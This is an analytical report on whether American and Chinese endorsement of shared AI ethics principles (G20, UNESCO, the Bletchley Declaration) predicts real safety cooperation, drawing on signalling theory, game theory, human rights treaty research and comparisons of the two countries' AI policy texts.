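# Do shared AI ethics principles across rival states predict real cooperation on safety?

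## The question, the documents and the meaning of cooperation

Since 2019, governments have issued joint statements on how states and companies should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China, the two leading AI powers and each other's main competitor, have both endorsed several of them. The statements share a vocabulary of safety, transparency, accountability and human control. People who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions for the technology, disagree about whether this shared vocabulary helps predict what the two governments will do when safety requires action from them.

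Two meetings in the autumn of 2026 show why. When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". President Donald Trump had posted earlier that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks, Trump too called for stronger cooperation on AI. Stan (2026) pointed out in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

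The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to the official Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but also told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without describing any. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He insisted in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department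 had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) called the military pledge "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

Others see shared wording as something to build on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects on which talks might succeed. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety during the Cold War, and that such cooperation usually starts with sustained dialogue. A sceptic can answer that "human control" is easy to endorse, since neither government wants to lose control of its own machines. The disagreement is partly about two separate questions, whether an endorsement reveals what a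 government already intends and whether it later changes what that government does.

### Principle documents

A principle document is a text in which a state or group of states says how it and others should develop or use AI, without taking on legal duties. A standard of conduct that states announce this way, such as keeping AI under human control, is called a declaratory norm.

The earliest document is the G20 AI Principles. In June 2019, in Tsukuba, Japan, ministers from the Group of 20 large economies, including China and the United States, endorsed five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They took the wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which China does not belong to. In their joint statement, the ministers called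 the principles "non-binding" (G20, 2019). In the annex, the G20 "supports" the principles, which are addressed to "stakeholders" in general, but only "takes note of" the accompanying recommendations, which cover what governments should do.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with a much longer text on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. They included China but not the United States, which was outside the agency at the time. UNESCO (2021) asks members to apply the recommendation's provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or whatever other measures they need.

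The third document comes closest to the kind of safety this report is about. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, came out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In it, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agree with the European Union that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments "resolve" to sustain their cooperation and to identify, understand and "as appropriate" act on the risks. They left each country to decide what was appropriate and set no timetable beyond a plan to meet again in 2024.

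Governments can also easily supplement texts of this kind with others that favor a different approach. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that in September 2026 innovation ministers of the same G20 urged countries to refrain from regulation that would hinder corporate innovation, including in AI. This does not contradict the 2019 principles, which require no regulation, but it gives a government that prefers to do nothing a second text to cite.

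### From declaration to conduct

It helps to picture a ladder with five rungs: declaration, signature, ratification, domestic law, changed conduct.

To issue a declaration, governments only have to agree on its wording, and no parliament votes on it. The Bletchley Declaration closes with a list of the "countries represented". It is not a treaty, although diplomats and scholars often speak of countries "signing" it.

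Signature in the strict sense applies to treaties. A government that signs one signals that it may join, and under the general law of treaties it should meanwhile avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It takes on the treaty's full obligations only through ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Decades can pass between signature and ratification. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has never ratified it, though the United States has. The United States signed the companion treaty on economic and social rights in 1977 and has never ratified it, though China has.

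Even a ratified treaty may have little force inside a country until the legislature turns it into domestic law. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that the substantive articles were not "self-executing", so American courts will not enforce them unless Congress passes a statute. The highest level of cooperation is conduct, meaning what officials, soldiers and companies routinely do.

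States do not have to take these steps in order. UNESCO's recommendation invites members to go straight from a declaration to national law, and a government can change its conduct for reasons unrelated to any text. But the order is a useful reminder of how far shared principles are from cooperation. All three AI documents are at the first step, as is the 2024 United Nations General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. The question is whether agreement at that step predicts the later ones.

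### Compliance, screening, constraint and decoupling

Compliance is conduct that matches a commitment, whether or not the commitment caused it. For example, in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If neither military had ever intended to let AI make these decisions, both would be complying even though the agreement had changed nothing.

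Suppose ten states pledge to test powerful AI models before release and ten others decline. Five years later, the first group tests nine models in ten and the second tests three in ten. The gap alone does not show that the pledge worked. If the first group was already testing nine in ten when it signed, the gap is due to screening (many scholars call it selection), because the states that signed were already more careful. If both groups were testing three in ten at the start and differed only in the pledge, the gap is due to constraint, because signing changed how states later behaved.

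An observer who sees only the fifth year cannot tell these two stories apart. A record of conduct before the pledge helps a good deal but is not conclusive. Voters in one of the states might grow worried about AI and elect a new government that joins the pledge and orders the tests. The state's conduct would improve right after it signed, but because of the voters' worry rather than the pledge.

The difference between screening and constraint hardly matters for prediction, because in both cases knowing who signed helps one guess who tests. It matters a great deal to a diplomat deciding whether to spend a year persuading a reluctant rival to sign. Under pure screening, that signature would be worthless and would make everyone else's less informative, whereas under constraint it might be the most valuable of all.

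Decoupling is a lasting gap between a state's formal commitments and its practice. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005), a sociological study, gives the example of Guatemala, which ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and all six of the main ones by 1992, yet saw abuses reach an extreme in 1994 and 1995. One case cannot show what would have happened without the treaties. A gap also doesn't always mean bad faith, because some governments ratify agreements that they lack the capacity to carry out. AI commitments have raised suspicions of decoupling too. UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but within days IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some of those members were known to use it for such surveillance.

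### A yardstick for cooperation

Summit communiqués use the word "cooperation" freely, so this report defines it more strictly. Safety cooperation here means conduct by rivals that lowers AI risk and that at least one of them would not have undertaken alone. The last condition excludes a lot of welcome activity. For instance, the Chinese company Tencent recently published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, with evaluations by outside testers, and Thorbecke counts this among several signs that Chinese developers are taking safety more seriously. Publishing it may well reduce risk, but if Tencent did so to satisfy regulators at home or customers abroad, the two rivals have acted in parallel rather than cooperated.

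Cooperation also comes in degrees. The five steps below run from least to most demanding, each with an American–Soviet example.

| Step | What has to happen | Cold War example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Officials of both governments meet to discuss AI risk | Strategic arms talks open in Helsinki, 1969 |
| 2. A working channel | Designated officials can reach each other quickly, and they use or regularly test the link | The Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |
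| 3. Exchange of safety information | One side gives the other something it needed and did not have, such as an incident warning or a test result | Advance notice of ballistic missile launches, under an agreement of 1988 |
| 4. Accepted tests or limits | Each side submits to a test, or gives up or delays something it wanted to do | Matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
| 5. Verified restraint | Each side can check that the other is keeping to the limit | On-site inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, from 1988 |

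The forms of cooperation are ranked by how much a state gives up and how far it exposes itself to its rival. Talks rank lowest and barely meet the definition, because they take little besides staff time and need not lower any risk on their own. A government that warns its rival about a dangerous flaw in an AI model admits the flaw and may reveal something the rival can exploit. A limit requires a state to give up a possible advantage, and verification requires it to let the rival inspect what it is doing. States don't always adopt these forms in order. The hotline came six years before the arms talks in Helsinki, and states can also return to weaker forms of cooperation.

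Only what the two sides have done counts, so announcing a step does not count as taking it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, after the September summit in Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. That agreement belongs on the first step. It would reach the second once people staffed both ends of the channel and exchanged messages. By the same rule, the military pledge that Bessent described would reach the fourth step only if one side had wanted to automate a major military decision and now held back.

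This yardstick measures what rivals do with each other, while the ladder from declaration to conduct covers the legal form of a commitment and what a single state does with it. Rivals can score high on the yardstick without a treaty. The withdrawals of 1991, for example, rested on public statements by two presidents.

### Why human rights treaties are the comparison

AI principle documents are poorly suited to statistical study. The oldest of the three is seven years old, nearly every major power has endorsed at least one, and there is only one pair of leading AI rivals. A researcher who wants to know how states act after endorsing good principles needs a field with many countries, many years and some independent record of conduct.

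Human rights law is the closest comparison. Most states join its main treaties. Of the six core treaties that Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui list, all adopted between 1965 and 1989, the convention on children's rights had 191 parties by 2001 and the convention on discrimination against women had 167. Even the least popular, the convention against torture, had 124. But enforcement is weak. Each treaty has a committee that gathers and publishes information about how members behave, but the committees cannot make a government obey, and governments know this when they ratify. A state that endorses an AI text is in a similar position, since it faces some embarrassment but no formal penalty if it breaks its word.

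There is also a long record of behaviour. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tracked government repression across countries from 1976 to 1999, using a scale for the most basic abuses, covering murder, torture, disappearance and long detention without charge. Researchers can therefore compare a state's conduct before and after it ratified, and compare it with the conduct of states that had not ratified. They need this kind of evidence to tell screening from constraint.

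Scholars already disagreed about what such a comparison should show, and their positions roughly match the terms above. Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, expect a treaty to make no difference and attribute any compliance to coincidence. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two scholars of international law, expected states mostly to comply, in part because governments join treaties that already reflect their interests, which is close to screening. Constructivists, who stress the influence of shared ideas, expect international organisations and campaigners to teach governments new standards over time, which is a form of constraint.

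The comparison with human rights treaties may mislead in either direction. A government that abuses its own citizens gives other governments little reason to do the same, whereas a state that abandons a limit on AI can expect its rival to abandon it too, and that prospect may keep both in compliance. On the other hand, human rights treaties are binding law that states have ratified, while the AI texts are declarations that are less demanding and not binding.

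## Theory: what a signature reveals about the state that signs

A government can sign a text whether or not it intends to keep the promises in it. Theories of why states sign disagree about whether outsiders can tell sincere signatories from insincere ones, and about whether the insincere ones may end up keeping their promises anyway.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without losing anything. A costly signal is an act burdensome enough that a state without serious intent would not imitate it. The burden has to be heavier for insincere states than for sincere ones. If every government had to pay ten million dollars to join an AI declaration, sincere and insincere ones could both afford it, and the list of members would be no more informative than before.

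*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can bear such a cost. They can sink costs by spending something at once, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by committing themselves so publicly that people at home will punish them if they back out. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. In the earlier model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), audience costs grow as a public confrontation drags on, so each leader can learn the other's true preferences from how long the other holds out. In the 1997 model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other. That is, they never send a costly signal and then fail to act on it. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, so the model is an idealisation.

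Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars now usually treat signalling and commitment as alternative mechanisms, a distinction that matches the one between screening and constraint. Money spent on troops can't be recovered whatever happens next, so spending it shows what a leader wants without changing it. A leader who ties their hands raises the penalty for backing down, which can both show intent and change later conduct.

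Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more: instalment costs, which a state incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs up front but can partly recover by following through. In experiments, Quek found that all four make a signal more credible when the costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. A national laboratory for testing AI models might carry reducible costs, since a government that never intends to test models would be wasting its money.

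Signing the Bletchley Declaration required little of governments beyond some staff time and a trip to England. A leader who ignored it would face an audience cost only if people at home knew about the promise and cared, and AI declarations do not seem to have decided any elections.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Trager, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the central result to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that a speaker can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer to the listener's. A pilot has no reason to lie to the control tower about the plane's altitude, but a used-car dealer may well lie about mileage. How informative American and Chinese statements on AI are therefore depends on the subject, and two governments that compete over chips may still tell each other the truth about accidents.

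### An invented example

Bayes' rule shows how much a signature should change our beliefs about a state. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 states are serious, meaning that they would make real sacrifices for AI safety if their rivals did too. When an AI declaration opens for signature, serious states sign with probability 0.95 and the other 700 with probability 0.85, because signing requires almost nothing of them and staying out looks bad.

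Then 285 serious states sign, and so do 595 others. The probability that a signatory is serious is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 0.32.

When almost all states sign, an observer learns much more from a refusal than from a signature. A signature should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that a state is serious from 30% to about 32%. A refusal should lower it to 12.5%, because only 15 of the 120 states that refuse are serious.

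Now suppose the states can also take a demanding step, such as letting foreign experts test their most powerful models before release. Sixty per cent of serious states and 10% of the others take it. That makes 180 serious states and 70 others, so the estimated chance that a state taking the step is serious rises from 30% to 72%. If the same state has also signed the declaration, and the two acts are independent within each group, the estimate rises only to 74%.

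These results depend on the ratio between the two groups' probabilities. For the signature it is 0.95 to 0.85, barely above one, while for the costly step it is six to one. The wording of the declaration has no direct effect. If the same text deterred unserious states so that only 30% of them signed, a signature would raise the estimate to 58%. Signatures are therefore more informative when signing is unattractive to states that don't mean it, and weakening a text to get every state to sign makes them less informative.

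### When talk is enough

Whether a state's promise needs backing to be credible depends on what the state could gain by breaking it. In a coordination problem, the parties mainly need to do the same thing, so talk is enough because nobody gains by deceiving. For example, if two coastguards need a shared radio frequency for emergencies and it doesn't matter which one they use, then once one announces its choice, the other has good reason to follow.

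By contrast, suppose two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma each decide whether to deploy a risky military AI system, with outcomes scored from 0 to 4. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both deploy, each gets 1. If only one deploys, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the rival does, a state is one point better off deploying, so both deploy and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Each would also gladly promise restraint beforehand, in the hope that the other believed it, but if the two meet only once, the promises change nothing.

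Suppose next that the system is also dangerous to its owner, so that deploying alone is worth only 2. A state now does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, but still does best to deploy if it expects its rival to deploy. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Talk is more promising here but may still fail, because even a state that has decided to deploy would promise restraint. It would get 2 rather than 1 if its rival held back.

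Which AI risks are coordination problems and which are prisoner's dilemmas is a matter of judgement. Setting up emergency contacts and agreeing on how to rank incidents by severity look like coordination problems. So does preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons by accident, which neither government could want. Limiting the training or release of more capable models looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least for leaders who believe that a lead would bring lasting power. Restraint in using AI for hacking also looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing test results may start as a coordination problem and become a prisoner's dilemma once the results expose a weakness that the other side could exploit.

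Loss of control over an advanced system is the hardest risk to classify because the classification depends on what leaders believe. Leaders face an assurance problem if they think such a system would endanger whoever built it, and a prisoner's dilemma if they think the danger is small and the prize large. Two governments can endorse "human control" in identical words while one sees an assurance problem and the other a prisoner's dilemma. Shared evidence about the danger may do more for cooperation than shared principles, since it can change what leaders expect to gain or lose.

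### Why high compliance may prove little

States seem to keep most of their international agreements with little enforcement. In the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists known as the managerial school found this encouraging. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply but disputed that this was grounds for encouragement.

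They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

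The comparison therefore has to allow for difficulty. Downs and his co-authors call this depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The earlier definition of safety cooperation includes the same condition. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend before it.

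A model of two countries that tax each other's imports shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, both set tariffs at 100%. Deeper cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%. With the values Downs and colleagues chose, even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on those values, but the pattern should hold wherever the problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

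Arms control offered some support. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. Compliance with such terms shows little about restraint. Late Cold War treaties required much more, but they came as the Soviet system was breaking up, so the earlier Soviet trend is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without them. Outside arms control, the trio point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

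The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War was far more ambitious, and they broke it repeatedly, in ways that are hard to explain as misunderstandings. Two American aircraft carriers weighed almost 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

Downs and his colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are rarer than game theorists assume. This is hard to check, because nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly. They also grant that new technology, prices and ideas have brought about more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But their warning is hard to dismiss for AI declarations. The G20 principles ask for so little that near-perfect compliance would be good news only if someone could name a government that had acted differently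 because of them.

The three also suggest, tentatively, that states sometimes have to choose between an agreement that many will join and one that requires much of its members. If so, the wide support for UNESCO's recommendation is a reason to expect little from it.

### The managerial case

The managerial school had answered much of this criticism before it was made. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) don't claim to have measured a general rate of compliance, and they doubt that anyone could. It is unclear, for example, how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a tendency to comply as a working assumption, which they justify by its usefulness to people who want treaties to work better.

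They give three reasons for it. First, reconsidering every commitment takes time and staff, so ministries tend to follow a rule once they have one. Second, the long preparation of a treaty shapes how a government sees its interests. In the ozone negotiations, the American position had to pass through the State Department, the departments of commerce and energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and several more. Third, officials generally feel bound by law, and other states react differently to a breach than to an unwelcome but lawful act. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence when no treaty prohibited it, the United States would have responded with military measures of its own, but building one in breach of the 1972 treaty would have put the whole relationship at risk.

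When states fall short of a treaty, the couple argue, the cause is often ambiguous text, a lack of capacity to carry it out, or social change that takes longer than the treaty allowed, and seldom deliberate calculation. A government can stop its own nuclear tests by deciding to, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Most AI safety measures are more like cutting emissions, because companies develop the models. The couple's argument therefore favours clearer rules, technical help and more openness over punishment.

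The two camps explain the same evidence differently. For over two decades, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit of oil at sea. From 1978, new rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and owners complied almost perfectly. The managerial school attributes this to inspectors being able to see the equipment. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the tanks, costing its owner some $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, so the managerial school still lacks a case in which openness worked alone.

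When governments cannot agree on strict rules, they may settle for a looser engagement, which critics dismiss as the lowest common denominator. Chayes and Chayes answer that it can be the start of "increasingly serious and concerted attention", which is their most useful point for AI. But their reasons for expecting compliance rest on years of negotiation, review by many agencies and legal obligation. A summit declaration involves little negotiation or agency review and is not legally binding. Full compliance also does not guarantee that an agreement works. In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes recall that members of the whaling convention kept entirely to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

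### Signing in order to defy

On both accounts, states that sign are at worst indifferent to what they sign. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that some dictators sign the treaty because they intend to break it and want their opponents to know that.

The convention obliges members to prosecute or extradite alleged torturers found on their territory. A dictator has little to fear from this while in office, but more once he has lost power and is abroad, as the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet learned in London in 1998, when British judges held that he could be extradited to Spain. A dictator who tortures and signs therefore makes losing power more dangerous for himself, and only one who is determined to keep it will readily sign. The opposition sees this and becomes discouraged.

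In the formal model, a government first decides whether to sign. Then it chooses a level of repression *t* while the opposition chooses a level of effort *e*, and the government survives with probability *t*/(*t* + *e*). The opposition does not know how much the government values office. A signatory that falls from power incurs a penalty *P*. When *P* is very low, every government signs, and when it is very high, none does. In between, the governments that sign are those that value office most. They are also the most inclined to torture, and they sign because they will repress hard enough to make the penalty unlikely.

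Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, of which 74 never signed. Regimes that later signed had already tortured more, by a third to a half of a standard deviation depending on the measure, though the gap was only borderline statistically significant. Signatories were also about half as likely to lose power at any given time as comparable regimes that had not signed. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because tenacious rulers were more likely to sign in the first place, and the test cannot separate this from the effect of a discouraged opposition. When they used ratification instead of signature, the survival result was no longer statistically significant.

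Vreeland (2008) offers another explanation in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, tracing both torture and signing to dictatorships in which power is shared. Rulers there face more defiance and so torture more, but they are also under more pressure to make gestures against torture. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, add that states that stay out face the embarrassment of being a pariah. A government with weak courts can avoid that embarrassment by ratifying and then torture at little legal risk, since victims have no reason to sue. Powell and Staton also found that 81% of states that ratified the convention broke it at least once in the same year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ratification signals good intentions.

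The defiance theory probably does not apply to AI declarations, since no official risks extradition for ignoring the Bletchley text. In the model, *P* is then close to zero and everyone signs. The theory is still a reason for caution about costly signals, because a costly signature can be evidence of bad intent. In the invented example, if 60% of serious states and 80% of the others signed a text, a signature would lower the estimated chance that a state is serious from 30% to 24%.

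### How insincere words might come to bind

In the theories above, governments already know what they want, and signing at most reveals it. Constructivists doubt that preferences are so fixed. A state may sign for show and later find that the principles it signed have changed what it can do, or even what it considers proper.

Scholars often describe the spread of an international norm in three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have joined, others adopt the norm in a cascade, to conform or to look respectable. Finally, people take it for granted and stop debating it. Women's suffrage followed this course. After the first organised demands in 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so over the next two decades, some without any pressure at home. Early adopters face controversy, so their signatures reveal more about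 them. In a cascade even indifferent governments join, so each new signature reveals less about the signatory, though the norm as a whole may be growing stronger.

In their "spiral model" of human rights change, Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described how pressure works on a single reluctant government. A repressive government at first denies that its conduct is anyone else's business. Under pressure from campaigners at home and abroad, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners or signing a treaty. It must then defend itself in the language of the norm, disputing the facts rather than the principle, which gives its critics a basis for pressing further. In the later phases it writes the norm into law and eventually keeps to it. A government can also get stuck partway, especially if it has silenced the campaigners.

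Schimmelfennig's theory of rhetorical action does not require states to be persuaded. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) asked why the European Union decided to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe although several members were reluctant. The supporters of enlargement had less bargaining power than its opponents, but they could appeal to the liberal values on which the Union claimed to rest. The opponents could not reject that argument without contradicting their own statements, so they gave way. In March 1998 the Union opened the accession process with ten countries.

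Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui combine this hope with the sceptics' doubts in what they call a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify human rights treaties for the sake of appearances, and may even use the respectability they gain as cover for worse repression, but campaigners can also use the promise to press them to comply. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc used the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 in this way.

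American and Chinese AI commitments lack much of what made these mechanisms work. The members of the European Union met constantly and belonged to a community whose good opinion they valued. The United States and China share no such community, although both seek the approval of third countries, which might shame them a little. Campaigners in the United States can quote a declaration against their government in court, in Congress and in the press, while those in China have far less room to do so. AI also changes every few months, so a norm that took eighty years to spread would lag far behind it.

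### Where the theories part company

The theories differ in what they predict about signatories before and after they sign, and about who breaks a promise and when.

| Theory | Conduct before signing | Conduct after signing | Where breaches occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Much like that of other states | No change | Wherever keeping the promise becomes expensive |
| Selection (Downs and colleagues) | Already close to the standard | Little change | In demanding agreements with weak enforcement |
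| Managerial (Chayes and Chayes) | Often short of the standard | Gradual improvement | Where rules are vague or states lack capacity |
| Defiance (Hollyer and Rosendorff) | Worse than that of non-signatories | Abuse continues, perhaps at a lower level as opposition fades | Among rulers most determined to keep power |
| Constructivist | Good among early signatories, mixed among late ones | Improvement after a delay | Where nobody can use the text to apply pressure |

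A state's conduct before it signed helps distinguish selection from defiance, and a change in the trend afterwards would count against both cheap talk and pure selection. The most useful disagreement between the managerial school and its critics is about remedies. If states improve their conduct once they receive clearer rules and technical help, the managerial school is right about the cause of breaches. If they improve only when a breach brings a penalty, Downs and his colleagues are right. Constructivists are the hardest to refute because they can always say that change needs more time, so anyone testing their view should set a deadline in advance.

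So few states have refused to sign AI declarations that the better test of a signature is whether the state keeps the declared standard when doing so requires a sacrifice. Suppose an American or Chinese laboratory has a model that fails a safety test while its rival is a few weeks behind. If the declaration has come to constrain the government, someone inside or outside it will cite the text and the release will wait, but a government that signed without meaning to be bound will let the release go ahead.

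## Text comparison: how far American and Chinese AI principles agree

Several groups of researchers have compared AI documents from different countries to see whether governments share a standard that they could keep or break. They found much of the same vocabulary, but tended to find less agreement when they looked at what each document required.

### Counting principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI guidelines from companies, governments, universities and other bodies. They tagged passages that expressed ethical principles and sorted them under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, but each of these five appeared in more than half. The researchers described this as a "global convergence".

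Grouping passages under broad headings creates some of the agreement being measured. Under avoiding harm, for instance, Jobin and colleagues counted passages on safety, security, precaution and prevention, so a guideline about hackers and one about robots injuring workers added to the same total. They stressed how much documents differed under the same heading. To make AI more transparent, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry. The totals also depend on who does the counting. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* compares several such reviews and finds only one principle, justice and fairness, that all of them treat as core.

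The sample is a bigger problem for comparing rival states. Twenty of the 84 documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none came from an issuer in China. The researchers accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Their study is good evidence that Western institutions had settled on a vocabulary by 2019, but not that China had adopted it.

In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found eight common themes in 36 influential documents and suggested that the themes might be the "normative core" of AI ethics. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, objected that people from different cultures can endorse the same principle and understand it differently. They compared eight principles from a Chinese national committee on AI governance with seven requirements from the European Union's expert group.

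Both lists include fairness, but the European text focuses on discrimination based on gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese text calls for upgrading all industries, narrowing the gaps between regions and preventing data monopolies. Both also include privacy. The European version protects people from both companies and the state. Fung and Etienne read the Chinese version as restricting only companies and malicious actors, which leaves the state with full access to personal data. Officials in Brussels and Beijing could therefore both report that they respect privacy while applying opposite rules on state access to the same data.

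The European text is also worded more firmly than the Chinese one. It says AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese text says developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" and "continuously improve" transparency. A promise to do as much as possible is hard to break, so we learn little from even perfect compliance with it.

Fung and Etienne attribute the differences between the Chinese and European principles to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. This is less convincing than their reading of the texts, since two short documents can't support a theory about two civilisations. They also cite surveys showing high trust in the Chinese government, but people may not answer such questions freely in a country where criticism can be punished. The European Union is also a poor stand-in for the United States, which regulates technology more lightly. Still, reading the text beneath the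 headings, as they do, is the right way to compare American and Chinese principles.

### Forty-four documents

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line in the original and extracted 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. They labelled each quotation by the risk it described, the way of governing AI it proposed, or both. Two of the authors then independently graded the overlap between the two countries in each category. They called it strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases.

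| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing experts and other interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration |
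| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The American and Chinese documents agree more on the risks of AI than on how to govern it. Only one of the eight risks has weak overlap, compared with five of the thirteen ways of governing AI. On transparency, for example, both sides' documents treat it as a problem when users know too little about an AI system, but they differ on whether and how developers should disclose information to outsiders.

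Some of the topics graded moderate also involve large differences. Both countries had a form of registration in 2024, but the American one applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, while the Chinese one applied to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. American documents encouraged outside audits for their own sake, while Chinese documents treated them mainly as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

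Dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, are the category closest to what this report means by safety. Siddiqui and colleagues found common ground on chemical and biological risks, but the two sides approached them differently. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as part of "content security", a heading that also covered gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to give a recipe for a hazardous chemical could pass the Chinese test and still give useful help to someone who asks about each step separately.

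On cybersecurity, both sides want to stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But another American order in the sample, aimed at China, restricts investment in "countries of concern", partly to keep AI from improving their hacking abilities. Two governments can agree that theft is a danger while suspecting each other of it. The team therefore suggests that official talks cover criminals and other non-state actors, whom both governments fear.

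They also recommend that talks on technical standards avoid national security and stick to the safety of commercial products. That is sensible advice for a diplomat who wants a meeting to succeed. It is less encouraging as a sign of cooperation on the most serious risks, because the two governments agree most strongly on matters where neither has much to lose.

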